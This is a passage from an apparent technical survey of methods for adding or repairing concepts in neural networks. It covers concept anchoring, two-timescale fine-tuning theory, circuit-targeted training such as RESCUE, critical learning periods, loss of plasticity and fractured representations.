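Other methods shape the hidden layers from the beginning. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose a direction for a concept in advance and pull labelled examples towards it. They scale each hidden representation z to length 1 and train with

L = L_task + λ₁ · average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ + λ₂ · (1 − z · v)

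The second term pushes the representations of different inputs apart. The third applies only to labelled examples and is zero when z points in the chosen direction v.

Fraser and Wielopolski trained networks to compress a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. About 83 noisy labels among 96,064 examples were enough to place red on the first hidden dimension in all 60 training runs. Removing that direction from a selected network spoiled its reconstruction of red but left lime and purple intact. Permanently deleting the weights for that dimension also damaged cyan, unless training had pushed other colours away from the dimension. They made this push strong early in training, while the representation was still easy to reshape, and weaker later.

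The tiny number of labels is encouraging, but the task is easier than supplying a missing concept. The amount of red is one of the network's inputs, and the network needs it to reconstruct the colour, so the labels only had to determine where the network encoded it. Fraser and Wielopolski haven't tested transformers, which they note might bypass an anchored direction through connections that skip layers.

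Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, spread concepts over several layers of an image classifier. They start with a table of classes and their attributes and group classes that share attributes. Dogs, cats and tigers form a general group as vertebrates, and cats and tigers form a more specific one as felines. The complete hierarchy of such groups is a concept lattice. They use general attributes as training targets in early parts of the network and specific ones in later parts.

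To match the levels of the lattice to the network, they sort the activations at each stage of the network into clusters and count how many classes an average cluster contains. A level whose groups average 12 classes goes to the earliest stage where clusters contain 12 or fewer. The loss then combines three parts:

L = α · (attribute losses) + β · (class-group losses) + final classification loss

At each supervised stage, the network predicts the attributes and a group of possible classes, and the next stage narrows the group. The attributes are defined for each class, so nobody has to label them in individual images. A language model supplied the attributes for two of the three datasets.

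Accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, was 91.9%, compared with 88.3% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. On CIFAR100, which also has 100 classes, it was 79.5%, compared with 76.6%. However, a simpler version with all the attribute layers at the end of the network scored 82.4% on CIFAR100, so gains in accuracy do not always come from matching concepts to depth.

Vemuri and colleagues also switched off 1% of the attributes to see whether the answers depended on them. Accuracy dropped to 60.6% on ImageNet100 and to 51.1% on CIFAR100, which suggests that the networks relied heavily on the attributes and that errors in a few of them would greatly reduce accuracy. On a third dataset, of animals, accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 91.5%. The attributes in that dataset may duplicate one another, or the network may have learned to classify the animals without them.

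## Choosing which weights to change and how fast

The methods described so far specify what a network should learn. A developer also has to decide which weights can change and how fast. Letting all the weights change freely may erase concepts the network already has, but freezing too many may leave it unable to represent the new one.

Researchers call damage to existing concepts "feature distortion". Suppose a network represents Ben correctly but its last layer gives him too little weight. Raising that weight would fix the error, but ordinary training adjusts every layer to reduce it, so the representation of Ben changes too. The changed representation fits the fine-tuning examples but may be wrong for other inputs. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that full fine-tuning can harm a network's performance on new kinds of data in this way.

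### A theorem about one missing feature

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, September 2026) gives the most direct formal result on adding a concept without such damage, for a network with one hidden layer. The network starts with every feature that a task requires except one, and the paper analyzes how much data the network needs to learn the missing feature.

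The input x is a list of d random numbers. The right answer is a sum over m + 1 features, each of which is a direction w* in the input:

y = σ(w₁*·x) + … + σ(wₘ₊₁*·x), where σ(z) = max(0, z)

The network has one hidden neuron for each feature and an output weight a for each neuron:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘ₊₁σ(wₘ₊₁·x)

At the start of fine-tuning, m neurons already match their features. The one remaining neuron is a spare, with a random direction and a tiny length α. Pretraining plausibly leaves such neurons because weight decay shrinks the ones a network doesn't use.

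Linear probing, which here means training only the network's own output weights, can't fill this gap. Suppose there are 20 old features, all at right angles to one another and to the missing one. By the paper's formulas, leaving out the missing feature gives an average squared error of 0.50, and the best reweighting of the old features lowers it to 0.36. The old features can match the average size of the missing contribution, but not how it varies with the input.

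Boursier and Flammarion therefore train both layers, but the output layer much faster than the hidden layer. In the idealised version, the output weights adapt so fast that they always have the best values for the current hidden weights.

The spare neuron then moves long before the others. A neuron of length α contributes only α times as much as a neuron of length 1, so it needs an output weight 1/α times as large to have the same effect. The update to a hidden neuron is proportional to its output weight, so the spare neuron moves 1/α times as fast as an old one. Because it is also shorter, the same movement turns it through an angle 1/α times as large, so its direction changes 1/α² times as fast. If α is 0.001, its direction changes a million times as fast, and the old neurons have hardly moved by the time the spare one has learned the missing feature.

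The theorem covers the limit in which α approaches zero and the old neurons stay still. With high probability, the cosine similarity between the spare neuron and the missing feature after training time t is at least

1 − e^(−c(t − Cm)), for t ≥ Cm

where c and C are constants. The spare neuron may thus make little progress for a time proportional to m, and then approaches the missing feature exponentially fast. The delay arises because the old output weights at first compensate for the gap. With 20 old features and a spare neuron at right angles to all the features, the formulas give starting output weights of about 1.04 for the old neurons and 0.04 for the spare one (rescaled to length 1). The right value for all of them is 1. Since the spare neuron starts with such a small output weight, it gets only a weak signal.

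The repair needs on the order of d examples, however many features the network already has. Learning all m + 1 features from scratch would need at least on the order of md examples, though Boursier and Flammarion give this figure in a remark, not in the theorem. With m = 20 and d = 500, ignoring constants, the repair takes 500 examples and learning from scratch takes at least 10,000.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

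- **The features have equal length and are at right angles to one another.** Boursier and Flammarion expect a weaker condition on the angles to suffice.
- **The dimension d is at least of order m².** With 20 old features, that means about 400, again ignoring constants. Otherwise, a randomly chosen starting direction may lead the spare neuron to a stable but wrong solution. Several spare neurons might remove this condition, but there is no proof.
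- **Exactly one feature is missing**, and the network has a spare neuron for it.
- **Pretraining has learned the other features perfectly.**

The missing feature depends directly on the input, like the old ones, so the theorem doesn't cover a result that the network has to build from another concept, as in two-hop questions.

### Five ways to fine-tune the same network

Boursier and Flammarion then compared five methods with m = 20, d = 500 and 4,000 examples. They drew the features at random, so the features differed in length and were not exactly at right angles to each other. The two-speed method used a learning rate of 0.01 for the output layer and 0.00001 for the hidden layer.

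To measure distortion, they refitted the output layer of each fine-tuned network to the pretraining task and recorded the remaining error. Refitting separates damage to the features from a change in how the output layer uses them.

| Method | Old features | New feature | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, one learning rate | Distorted from the start | Not reliably learned | Highest of the five by the end |
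| Linear probing | Unchanged | Not learned | Stops falling early |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | Distorted later | Partly learned, late | Low at first, then rises |
| Fast output layer, slow hidden layer | Almost unchanged | Learned | Very low |
| Penalty on distance from the old hidden weights | Almost unchanged | Learned | Very low |

All the methods except linear probing brought the training error close to zero, so a developer could not have told them apart by training error alone. A network trained from random weights on the same 4,000 examples also fitted them almost perfectly, but its error on new data was too high to show on the graphs.

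Probing followed by full fine-tuning is a common remedy for distortion, but it failed here. The error on new data was lowest at epoch 160, before the network had properly learned the missing feature. By epoch 5,000, the network had learned part of the feature but had distorted the others, and the error was higher. Probing gives the old features output weights that compensate for the missing one, and those weights have to change again once the new feature forms. With a single learning rate, the hidden layer changes along with them.

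Boursier and Flammarion report that even a small distortion of an old feature, with a cosine similarity of about 0.997 between the original and altered versions, noticeably worsened the predictions. At that similarity, the part of the new direction perpendicular to the old one is nearly 8% of its length, and the errors of 20 such neurons add up.

The distance penalty worked well partly because the researchers applied it only to the hidden layer. A spare neuron close to zero can turn in any direction with little penalty, and its output weight can grow freely. Penalising changes to all the weights gave much worse results. The two best methods also needed many more epochs than the others, so protecting the old features took extra computation.

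The theorem assumes an ideal starting point, so a further test used a pretrained network with 100 neurons that had learned 20 features. The new task combined 10 of these with one new feature. The two-speed method and the penalty again recovered the new feature with little distortion, although this test used 8,000 examples and more epochs. This makes the result more credible for small networks, but a language model has dozens of layers and no neuron labelled as spare.

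### Choosing a layer

In a network with many layers, a developer can train one layer and freeze the rest. Royer and Lampert (2020) studied this in *A Flexible Selection Scheme for Minimum-Effort Transfer Learning*, using image classifiers that are given familiar objects in an unfamiliar form, such as sketches instead of photographs. In such cases, the later layers may still be able to use a representation of a cat, while the earlier layers fail to produce that representation from a sketch.

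Their method, flex-tuning, fine-tunes a separate copy of the network for each layer, plus one copy in which every layer changes, and keeps the copy that does best on held-out examples. For a network with 20 layers, that takes 21 training runs. A faster version takes two:

1. Fine-tune all the layers.
2. Copy one tuned layer at a time into the original network and measure the accuracy.
3. Go back to the original network and fine-tune only the layer whose copy helped most.
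4. Keep this network or the fully tuned one, whichever is more accurate on held-out examples.

Royer and Lampert report that flex-tuning almost always beat the standard methods, particularly for large networks with little new data. For many changes in the appearance of images, training an early or middle layer worked better than training the last one. The approach is now better known as surgical fine-tuning, from the title of a 2022 paper by Yoonho Lee and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where training only the middle layers gave better results on school mathematics than training all of them.

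### Low-rank updates

LoRA limits the change in another way, because what it adds to each frozen weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many as W.

Adding a missing feature may need very little of this capacity. In Boursier and Flammarion's network, setting the spare neuron to the right direction changes one row of the hidden matrix, which is a rank-1 update. They note that LoRA could solve their task. But a rank-1 update can also change every row. A low rank limits how varied the changes are, but doesn't determine which existing features they affect or how strongly. Low-rank updates can therefore still cause considerable damage, as one of the comparisons below shows.

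### Constructive Circuit Amplification

A more selective approach is to find the circuit that performs a task and train only its components. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to school mathematics problems in four language models with 2 to 13 billion weights.

They took problems that a model sometimes solved correctly and sometimes got wrong, and looked for the pivotal token, the first one in a solution that changes the final answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. To find it, they gave the model longer and longer beginnings of one solution and let it complete each with its most likely words. In one problem about a school class, the model had written that six girls were absent, "but". It reached the right answer if the next word was "the" and a wrong one if it was "no".

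They then gave each attention head and each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its output by 1 + m. With the model's weights frozen, they trained the mask to minimise

−(score of the right token − score of the wrong token) + λ · (sum of all mask values)

The second term keeps most mask values at zero. The components that remain are those that favour the right token when amplified. Finally, they trained only these components, for up to 50 steps, to increase the same difference in scores.

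| Model | Original accuracy | Selected components trained | All components trained | LoRA | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 0.17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% | 1.59% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% | 0.44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% | 0.25% |

The gains are real but modest, and the test problems came from the same 100 templates as the training problems, with different details. Training on the same pivotal tokens without selecting any components worked about as well (fourth column). Side effects were also similar. Scores on four general measures of knowledge and truthfulness changed by between −0.6 and +2.0 percentage points, with or without selection.

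Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding the right tokens to train on. Selecting which components to train did help in one case, where Prakash and colleagues used a cruder method to find the tokens. Gemma-2-9B's score on a trivia test fell by 4.0 points when they trained all components, but by only 0.4 when they trained the selected ones. The comparison with LoRA is harder to interpret because the LoRA training used ordinary solutions instead of pivotal tokens.

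### RESCUE

A model may also fail because some components interfere with a correct computation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, looked for such components in September 2026. The units in their search were the rows of the matrices in a transformer's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. The method has four steps:

1. Collect questions that the model gets wrong and have another language model correct its solutions with as few changes as possible. Search for a small set of rows whose silencing makes the corrected solutions more likely, without affecting questions that the model already gets right.
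2. Let the model write its own solutions with those rows silenced, reward the good ones, and adjust the choice of rows.
3. Switch rows back on if they turn out to be unnecessary.
4. In the original model, train only the rows that remain, using the corrected solutions.

On a mixed set of failed mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 6% to 69% when the researchers silenced 1.40% of the rows, and to 75.5% when they trained those rows instead. Silencing 1.49% of the rows in Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy from 0% to 50.5%, and training them raised it to 53.5%. These scores appear to include the three quarters of the problems that were used for training, so the standard benchmarks are a fairer test. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B improved from 80% to 91%, compared with 88% for LoRA. The table shows the benchmark results for Llama-3.1-8B.

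| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder problems) | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 48% | 62.4% |
| LoRA | 50% | 29% | 56.6% |
| Rows from step 1 only | 73% | 42% | 60.0% |
| RESCUE | 77% | 47% | 61.2% |

LoRA made the model considerably worse at the subject it was being trained to improve, as expected from feature distortion. RESCUE avoided most of this damage. On medical questions, it raised accuracy on the repair sets from 0–3% to 79–81%, but on the full benchmark one model gained only one point and the other gained nothing. The medical repair seems to have taught the models those particular questions more than any general skill.

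The choice of rows mattered for silencing. Liu and colleagues started the same search from random sets with the same number of rows, ten times for each of four types of problem. Average accuracy after silencing was 0–13.5%, compared with 90–95% for the rows that RESCUE found. However, they didn't train the random rows, so this comparison doesn't show that the choice also matters for training.

Many of the selected rows also depended on the wording of the problems. For one type of problem, silencing them raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 1% to 91%, but when the researchers reworded the problems, silencing the same rows raised it only from 17% to 25%. Across all types, the average gain on reworded problems was 15 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 46 for Llama-3.1-8B.

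If silencing a few rows is enough to produce a right answer, the rest of the model must already be able to produce it. The model was failing to use a capability it had, as happens when a wrapper hides a working capability. Constructive Circuit Amplification is also limited to existing capabilities, because it can only learn from problems that the model sometimes solves.

### Circuits that move during training

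Both methods select components before training, on the assumption that these will remain the right ones. In *Navigating by Old Maps* (May 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues challenged this assumption. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and logic while trying to preserve accuracy on general science questions, and remapped each task's circuit at regular intervals.

To measure how much a circuit had changed, they estimated the effect of each connection between components on the output, then added up the changes in these effects. The circuits changed substantially, even for tasks on which the model had started with 100% accuracy. Connections in the attention layers changed more than those in the MLPs. The total also rises when the same connections become stronger, so a large change doesn't prove that the task has moved to different components.

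Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic in three ways, changing all the weights, only the 800 weight matrices in the original circuit, or 800 matrices chosen at random in the same proportions of attention and MLP. Both restricted versions did better than full fine-tuning, but training the original circuit had no substantial advantage over training the random matrices. The improvement evidently came from restricting the change rather than from targeting the circuit. When they varied the number of matrices from 500 to 4,000, the circuit had an advantage only at around 3,000 to 3,500, which is nearly 80% of the matrices and too many for the repair to be considered targeted.

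They suggest that earlier successes came from tasks that depend mainly on stored facts, because facts are mostly in the MLPs, where circuits change less. To test this, they trained the model to forget either a set of biology facts or the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After training on the circuit for the biology facts, the model got 73.6% of the questions wrong, compared with 71.6% after training on random matrices. For repeated sequences, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. The circuit's advantage over random matrices was larger for the facts, as predicted, but two points is still small.

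These results agree with those of Prakash and colleagues, whose models improved about as much without any selection. They are weaker evidence against RESCUE, which changes only MLP rows and selects them individually, whereas *Navigating by Old Maps* trained or froze whole matrices. A matrix can contain thousands of rows, so selecting a small group of important rows might be worthwhile even if selecting whole matrices is not.

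### Predicting the later circuit

If the circuit before training is a poor guide, one could try to predict the circuit after training. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, August 2026) proposes a way to do this. Hang Chen is the first author of both papers.

They begin with a brief trial run, which trains the model on 1% of the data for one epoch at 1% of the usual learning rate. This shows the direction in which the weights start to move. Let E be a component's estimated effect on the answer, and let S measure how E responds to changes in the weights. If the trial run changes the weights θ by Δθ, and full training moves them K times as far in the same direction, then

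E after training ≈ E now + ½ · [S(θ) + S(θ + K·Δθ)] · K·Δθ

The formula averages the sensitivity at the start and at the predicted end. K isn't known in advance, so the researchers average the result over ten values of K. They then either train the top 20% of individual weights (which they call neurons) or use LoRA with higher ranks for the more important matrices. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on arithmetic with different ways of choosing the weights.

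| Basis for choosing | Individual weights | LoRA ranks |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15.7% | 71.8% |
| Random | 43.8% | 76.4% |
| Circuit before training | 55.8% | 83.5% |
| Circuit after the trial run | 87.2% | 99.6% |
| Predicted circuit | 98.8% | 100% |

Most of the improvement over the original circuit came from the trial run. The extrapolation added 12 points for individual weights and almost nothing for LoRA, though Chen and colleagues report that it helped more on harder arithmetic. The fastest version of flex-tuning had already used a trial run, choosing a layer after one epoch of training the whole network.

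The original circuit did better than a random choice here, unlike in the May experiment on arithmetic. The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because they selected different units and only the earlier one trained on the science questions at the same time. Full fine-tuning scored 15.7%, which is surprisingly low for such a task. The training settings may have suited restricted updates better, which would exaggerate the benefit of selection. All the tasks had very short answers, and the method may not work as well when a model must write a long solution.

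### Strengthening a circuit and creating one

Chen, Zhu and Wang point out that selecting a circuit beforehand makes little sense for an entirely new task, because the model has no circuit for it yet. Their experiments don't test that case, because a pretrained language model has already seen plenty of arithmetic and logic.

In Boursier and Flammarion's network, the spare neuron has almost no output before training, so doubling or silencing it barely changes the answer. A search of the kind used in Constructive Circuit Amplification or RESCUE would therefore not select it. Training only the selected neurons would then freeze the one neuron that could learn the missing feature without disturbing the others. This is an inference from how the methods work, because neither team tried to teach a model a concept it entirely lacked.

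If a concept is latent, it makes sense to train the components that already carry it, which a trial run can help to find. If the concept is absent, the developer has to leave some unused capacity free to change. Small learning rates or a distance penalty can protect the existing features while the new one forms, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance where it will form. Zhang and colleagues retrained the upper layers on isolated facts, which is an intermediate case because the facts were new to those layers but already present elsewhere in the model.

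## When the repair comes too late

A developer may choose good examples and the right weights to train and still fail because of what the network learned earlier. At least three obstacles can cause this:

- Stiff weights: after long training, the weights respond poorly to new data.
- Unconnected copies: the network has learned the concept separately for different contexts, so correcting one copy leaves the others unchanged.
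- Too few layers: the concept forms so deep in the network that not enough layers remain to use it.

These cases look alike from the outside because more training on the same data helps little in each. Most of the evidence on timing comes from small networks, and later work has weakened some of it.

### Blurred images early in training

Children born with cataracts may never see well if surgeons remove the cataracts too late. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in image classifiers. For the first part of training, they blurred the 32-by-32-pixel photographs in CIFAR-10 by shrinking each one to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on sharp images for 160 epochs, as long as a comparison network trained only on sharp images.

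If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate, with up to three times the error of the comparison network. For example, if the comparison network got 92% of images right, three times the error would mean getting 76% right. The researchers also blurred the images for only 40 epochs, starting at different times. This did the most harm around epoch 30, while the network was improving fast, and little or none later.

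Networks recovered fully from some early deficits, including training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. A network can learn to classify blurred images to some extent without using fine detail, but it has nothing to learn from noise. Having learned a poor substitute for a concept may therefore hinder later repair more than having learned nothing.

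Achille and colleagues examined what had changed inside the network using Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights affect the output. It rose early in training and then fell, and the harm done by blurring rose and fell in the same pattern. In a normal network, the middle layers held the most Fisher information. After 100 epochs of blur, the top layers held the most, and this hardly changed when training switched to sharp images. They concluded that the network had lost the ability to reorganise and that no amount of further training would repair the damage.

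The falling learning rate could also explain the lasting damage. It fell by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs of blur, the network got its first sharp images at less than 5% of the original rate. Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant rate and again found lasting damage. But that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting rate, and they did not raise it when they switched to sharp images.

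### Two pathways in a deep linear network

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found a similar effect in a network simple enough to analyse. It is a version of the deep linear network of Saxe and colleagues, with two separate stacks of layers whose outputs add up. Let a and b be the strengths with which the two pathways have learned a mode with singular value s. Training ends when a + b = s. If each pathway has two layers of equal strength, then

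growth of a ∝ a(s − a − b) and growth of b ∝ b(s − a − b)

Suppose s is 10 and both pathways start at 0.01. If b is blocked until a reaches 1, a is then 100 times as strong as b. Once b is unblocked, both grow by the same percentage at each step, so a ends at about 9.9 and b at about 0.1. Blocking b after both have reached 5 changes nothing, because no error remains to drive learning.

When each pathway has D layers of equal strength, the factors a and b in the first formula become a^(2 − 2/D) and b^(2 − 2/D). The stronger pathway then also grows by a larger percentage, so a short early block has a greater effect in a deep network. In simulations with four layers per pathway, blocking one pathway for the first 150 epochs left the other to learn every feature, while the same block from epoch 750 to 900 had almost no effect. The learning rate was constant, so a declining learning rate can't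 explain the difference.

This model explains a lasting change in the representation, but not the extra errors on blurred images, because the two pathways together still give the right output. The blocked pathway could also still learn. In another simulation, Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway for 200 epochs and permanently removed one feature from the other. After the block ended, the blocked pathway learned exactly that feature.

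The network's weights were fine, but until then there had been no error to correct them. The same could happen with a language model that has memorised a birthday for the phrase "Ann's friend". Asking for that birthday again produces no error, so training doesn't push the model to identify the friend as Ben. A repair needs examples that the existing solution gets wrong. Kleinman and colleagues report a related problem in which earlier training does harm when a network moves to a new task, if the brittle features it learned explain the new data well enough.

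### Restarting the learning rate

In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images and then on clean ones for 160 epochs. With the usual declining learning rate, he found the same kind of lasting damage as in the original experiment. When he reset the rate to its starting value of 0.1 as the clean images arrived, which the original experiment had not done, the damage almost disappeared.

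Restarting at higher learning rates consistently gave better results, while restarting at 0.001 could make things worse. After 20 epochs, for example, the ordinary schedule still had a rate of about 0.054, so restarting at 0.001 lowered it.

This wider problem, in which a network becomes worse at learning from new data as it trains, is called loss of plasticity. It can happen even when the early data are good. Pawlak first trained networks on only 1,000 clean images, 2% of the training set, and then on the full set for 160 epochs. They ended up less accurate than networks that had the full set from the start. The gap grew with longer training on the small set, and it was larger than the gap caused by any of the image corruptions. Restarting the learning rate removed the gap completely.

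These results contradict the claim that no amount of further training can repair early damage, at least for this kind of network. They are consistent with the weaker claim that ordinary training with a declining learning rate doesn't repair it. A small difference also remained after early training on pixelated images. The evidence is a single preprint that uses one dataset and shows the accuracies only in graphs.

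The restart worked less well when Pawlak corrupted only some classes of image. The finished networks often confused the corrupted classes with the others, although overall accuracy could remain high. The weaker result matters because this version of the experiment is the most like a gap in a single concept.

The restart also took 160 epochs on the full dataset, as long as training the comparison network from random weights, so it is not a limited repair. A high learning rate changes every layer substantially, which risks distorting existing features. Boursier and Flammarion, by contrast, protected those features by training the hidden layer very slowly. A developer who wants to keep most of a network as it is may be unable to use the rate that frees the weights.

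### Suppressing an attention pattern and releasing it

Researchers can suppress one internal pattern in a language model without changing the training text. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) with BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. During training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may connect "nests" with "ugly" and another with "builds". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure. It appears abruptly, and soon afterwards the model gets much better at grammar.

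To test whether grammar depends on this pattern, they added a penalty to the loss:

L = L_words + λ · (sum of the attention between grammatically connected words)

A positive λ discourages the pattern, and setting λ to zero removes that pressure. The grammar score in the table is the share of sentence pairs in which the model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. Each value is an average over three starting points.

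| Suppression | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| First 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |

After 3,000 steps of suppression, the pattern recovered fully, appearing sooner and more strongly than usual. The loss was also slightly lower at 100,000 steps, but the difference was no longer significant at 300,000.

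Models still suppressed at around 6,000 steps began to improve in another way, apparently by using the content of distant words instead of grammatical neighbours. When Chen and colleagues stopped suppressing the pattern well after this change, it never showed its usual sharp rise, and the models predicted words less well than normal models did. Stopping during the change gave the worst results on every measure. Altering the training while a network is moving from one solution to another may therefore do more harm than waiting.

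The learning-rate explanation doesn't fit this case well. The researchers planned for a million steps with a slowly declining rate, so the rate should still have been about 90% of its peak at 100,000 steps. The two-pathway account fits better, because the alternative strategy had already removed much of the error that would have driven learning of the grammatical one.

However, the evidence that the loss is permanent is limited. The comparison of release times tested some models at 100,000 steps and others 50,000 steps after release. The results at 300,000 steps include no model released after long suppression. Chen and colleagues also only removed the penalty, though they could have rewarded the pattern by making λ negative, as they did in models that had never been suppressed. Rewarding it throughout training gave good grammar scores but a much higher loss (2.39 at 100,000 steps), so a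 brief reward might work better. Nobody has reported trying this after long suppression. The experiment shows that the pattern did not return by itself within the time tested, but not whether targeted training could bring it back.

### People known only from single facts

The study closest to the example of Ann's friend's birthday is *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (June 2026). Karmim, Martí and colleagues invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and six attributes such as a birthday. They split these people into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person in the same group as their friend and enemy. They then trained GPT-2 models from random weights on short biographies of everyone.

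In the simplest condition, pretraining included only single facts for both groups. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about the first group and tested it on both.

| Fine-tuning | First group, two-hop | Second group, single facts | Second group, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, single facts only | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| LoRA, single facts and two-hop questions | 8% | 93% | 1% |
| All weights, single facts and two-hop questions | 99% | 1% | 1% |

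With LoRA, the model knew nearly all the single facts about the second group but almost never combined them. Changing all the weights taught it to answer two-hop questions about the first group but erased what it knew about the second. The 99% result shows that the weights could still change a great deal, but the model may have memorised the answers without identifying anyone's friend.

Karmim and colleagues then added two-hop statements about the first group to the pretraining text, in eight combinations of formats. Some statements named the bridge entity (Ben in "Ann's friend Ben was born on 3 May"), and others omitted it. They fine-tuned on three quarters of the first group and tested on the rest. Two-hop accuracy rose to 54% when the statements omitted the bridge entity but stayed at 2% when they named it. The best mixture, which also included facts in a structured format, reached 76%.

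Two-hop accuracy for the second group stayed at 1–2% in every condition. A similar-sized model built like Llama gave the same result. The model answered none of the second group's two-hop questions correctly even when it got both single facts right, so forgotten facts did not cause the failure.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see people in two-hop contexts during pretraining to answer two-hop questions about them. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion. The second group was missing from both the two-hop pretraining text and the two-hop fine-tuning, so its results show that the ability didn't transfer to these people, not that a direct repair would have failed. Even for the first group, pretraining contained statements of the same kind as the test answers, so the model may have recalled whole statements. Three-hop accuracy of 1–2% everywhere also suggests that it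 hadn't learned a general way to combine facts, and the researchers suspect that it learned associations specific to each person.

Zhang and colleagues reduced a similar failure by retraining the upper layers on single facts and mixing in the original training data to preserve what the model had already learned. Karmim and colleagues used neither method for the second group. Their models are also small, with at most 774 million weights, and they leave open whether related facts that occur together in ordinary text could replace the two-hop statements.

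### Concepts in unconnected copies

A network may also learn several unconnected copies of the same concept. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that conventional training tends to produce such copies, and they call the result a fractured entangled representation. (This is a different Kumar from the one cited for the 2022 work on feature distortion.) The representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with separate mechanisms in different contexts, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect one another.

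Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, and one can display each hidden neuron's activity as a picture too.

One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors selected pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations. The researchers then took the same architecture with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks differ inside:

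- In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth.
- In the trained network, the hidden layers contain an irregular patchwork, and the two halves match only at the output.
- Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained network, such changes distort the picture in meaningless ways.

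Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the order of learning. Symmetry appeared among the Picbreeder skull's ancestors long before anything resembled a skull, so later changes could build on it. A network that learns the two halves of the skull separately would have to merge them afterwards, which they expect to be hard, "if possible at all". This claim matters most for repair, but they argue for it without testing it. They did not fine-tune the trained network to merge the halves, or compare how fast the two networks learn a new face.

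Kumar and colleagues tested whether the disorder came from looking at single neurons, since a network can represent a concept as a combination of them. The difference between the networks remained when they examined other combinations and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. It also remained when they trained networks with a more common type of neuron.

A harder objection is that a network trained on one picture gains little from learning a general rule. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might learn symmetry once and reuse it. The researchers accept this possibility and leave testing it to future work. They reply that rare topics will always have few examples, so copies may remain there. Picbreeder's visitors may also have favoured symmetrical pictures, a kind of guidance that ordinary training lacks.

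The evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 in all three trials. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have merged its ways of counting, or it may have separate ones that all work, and we can't tell which from correct answers.

Copies can merge during ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues' transformer, for example, came to represent Ben consistently across questions. This is evidence against copies being permanent, though the model was trained for a very long time on many varied questions about the same people.

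*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) provides more direct evidence that language models can store separate copies of the same knowledge. For example, a model may learn the same fact separately in English and Swahili. In the worst case, it builds a parallel representation for every form, which uses up capacity and requires more data. Howe and Wingate tried the obvious repair, training on synthetic examples that place two forms side by side, and found that a model could learn these examples easily without merging its representations. Their interventions switched abruptly between success and failure as the number of forms changed.

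*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues for the hypothesis that transformers tend to represent independent parts of a problem separately, even when they have room for one joint representation. In one of its test settings, the joint representation would vary in 242 dimensions and the separate parts in only 10. This tendency would reduce entanglement, but a model could represent colour and shape separately and still have two copies of each.

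### Telling the obstacles apart

Stiff weights should make a network slow to learn any new material. A developer can check for them by giving the same repair data to the damaged network and to a new one of the same design. If only the new network learns the concept, the developer can raise the damaged network's learning rate. If the damaged network then learns the concept, stiff weights were probably the problem, and the developer has to check what else the higher rate changed.

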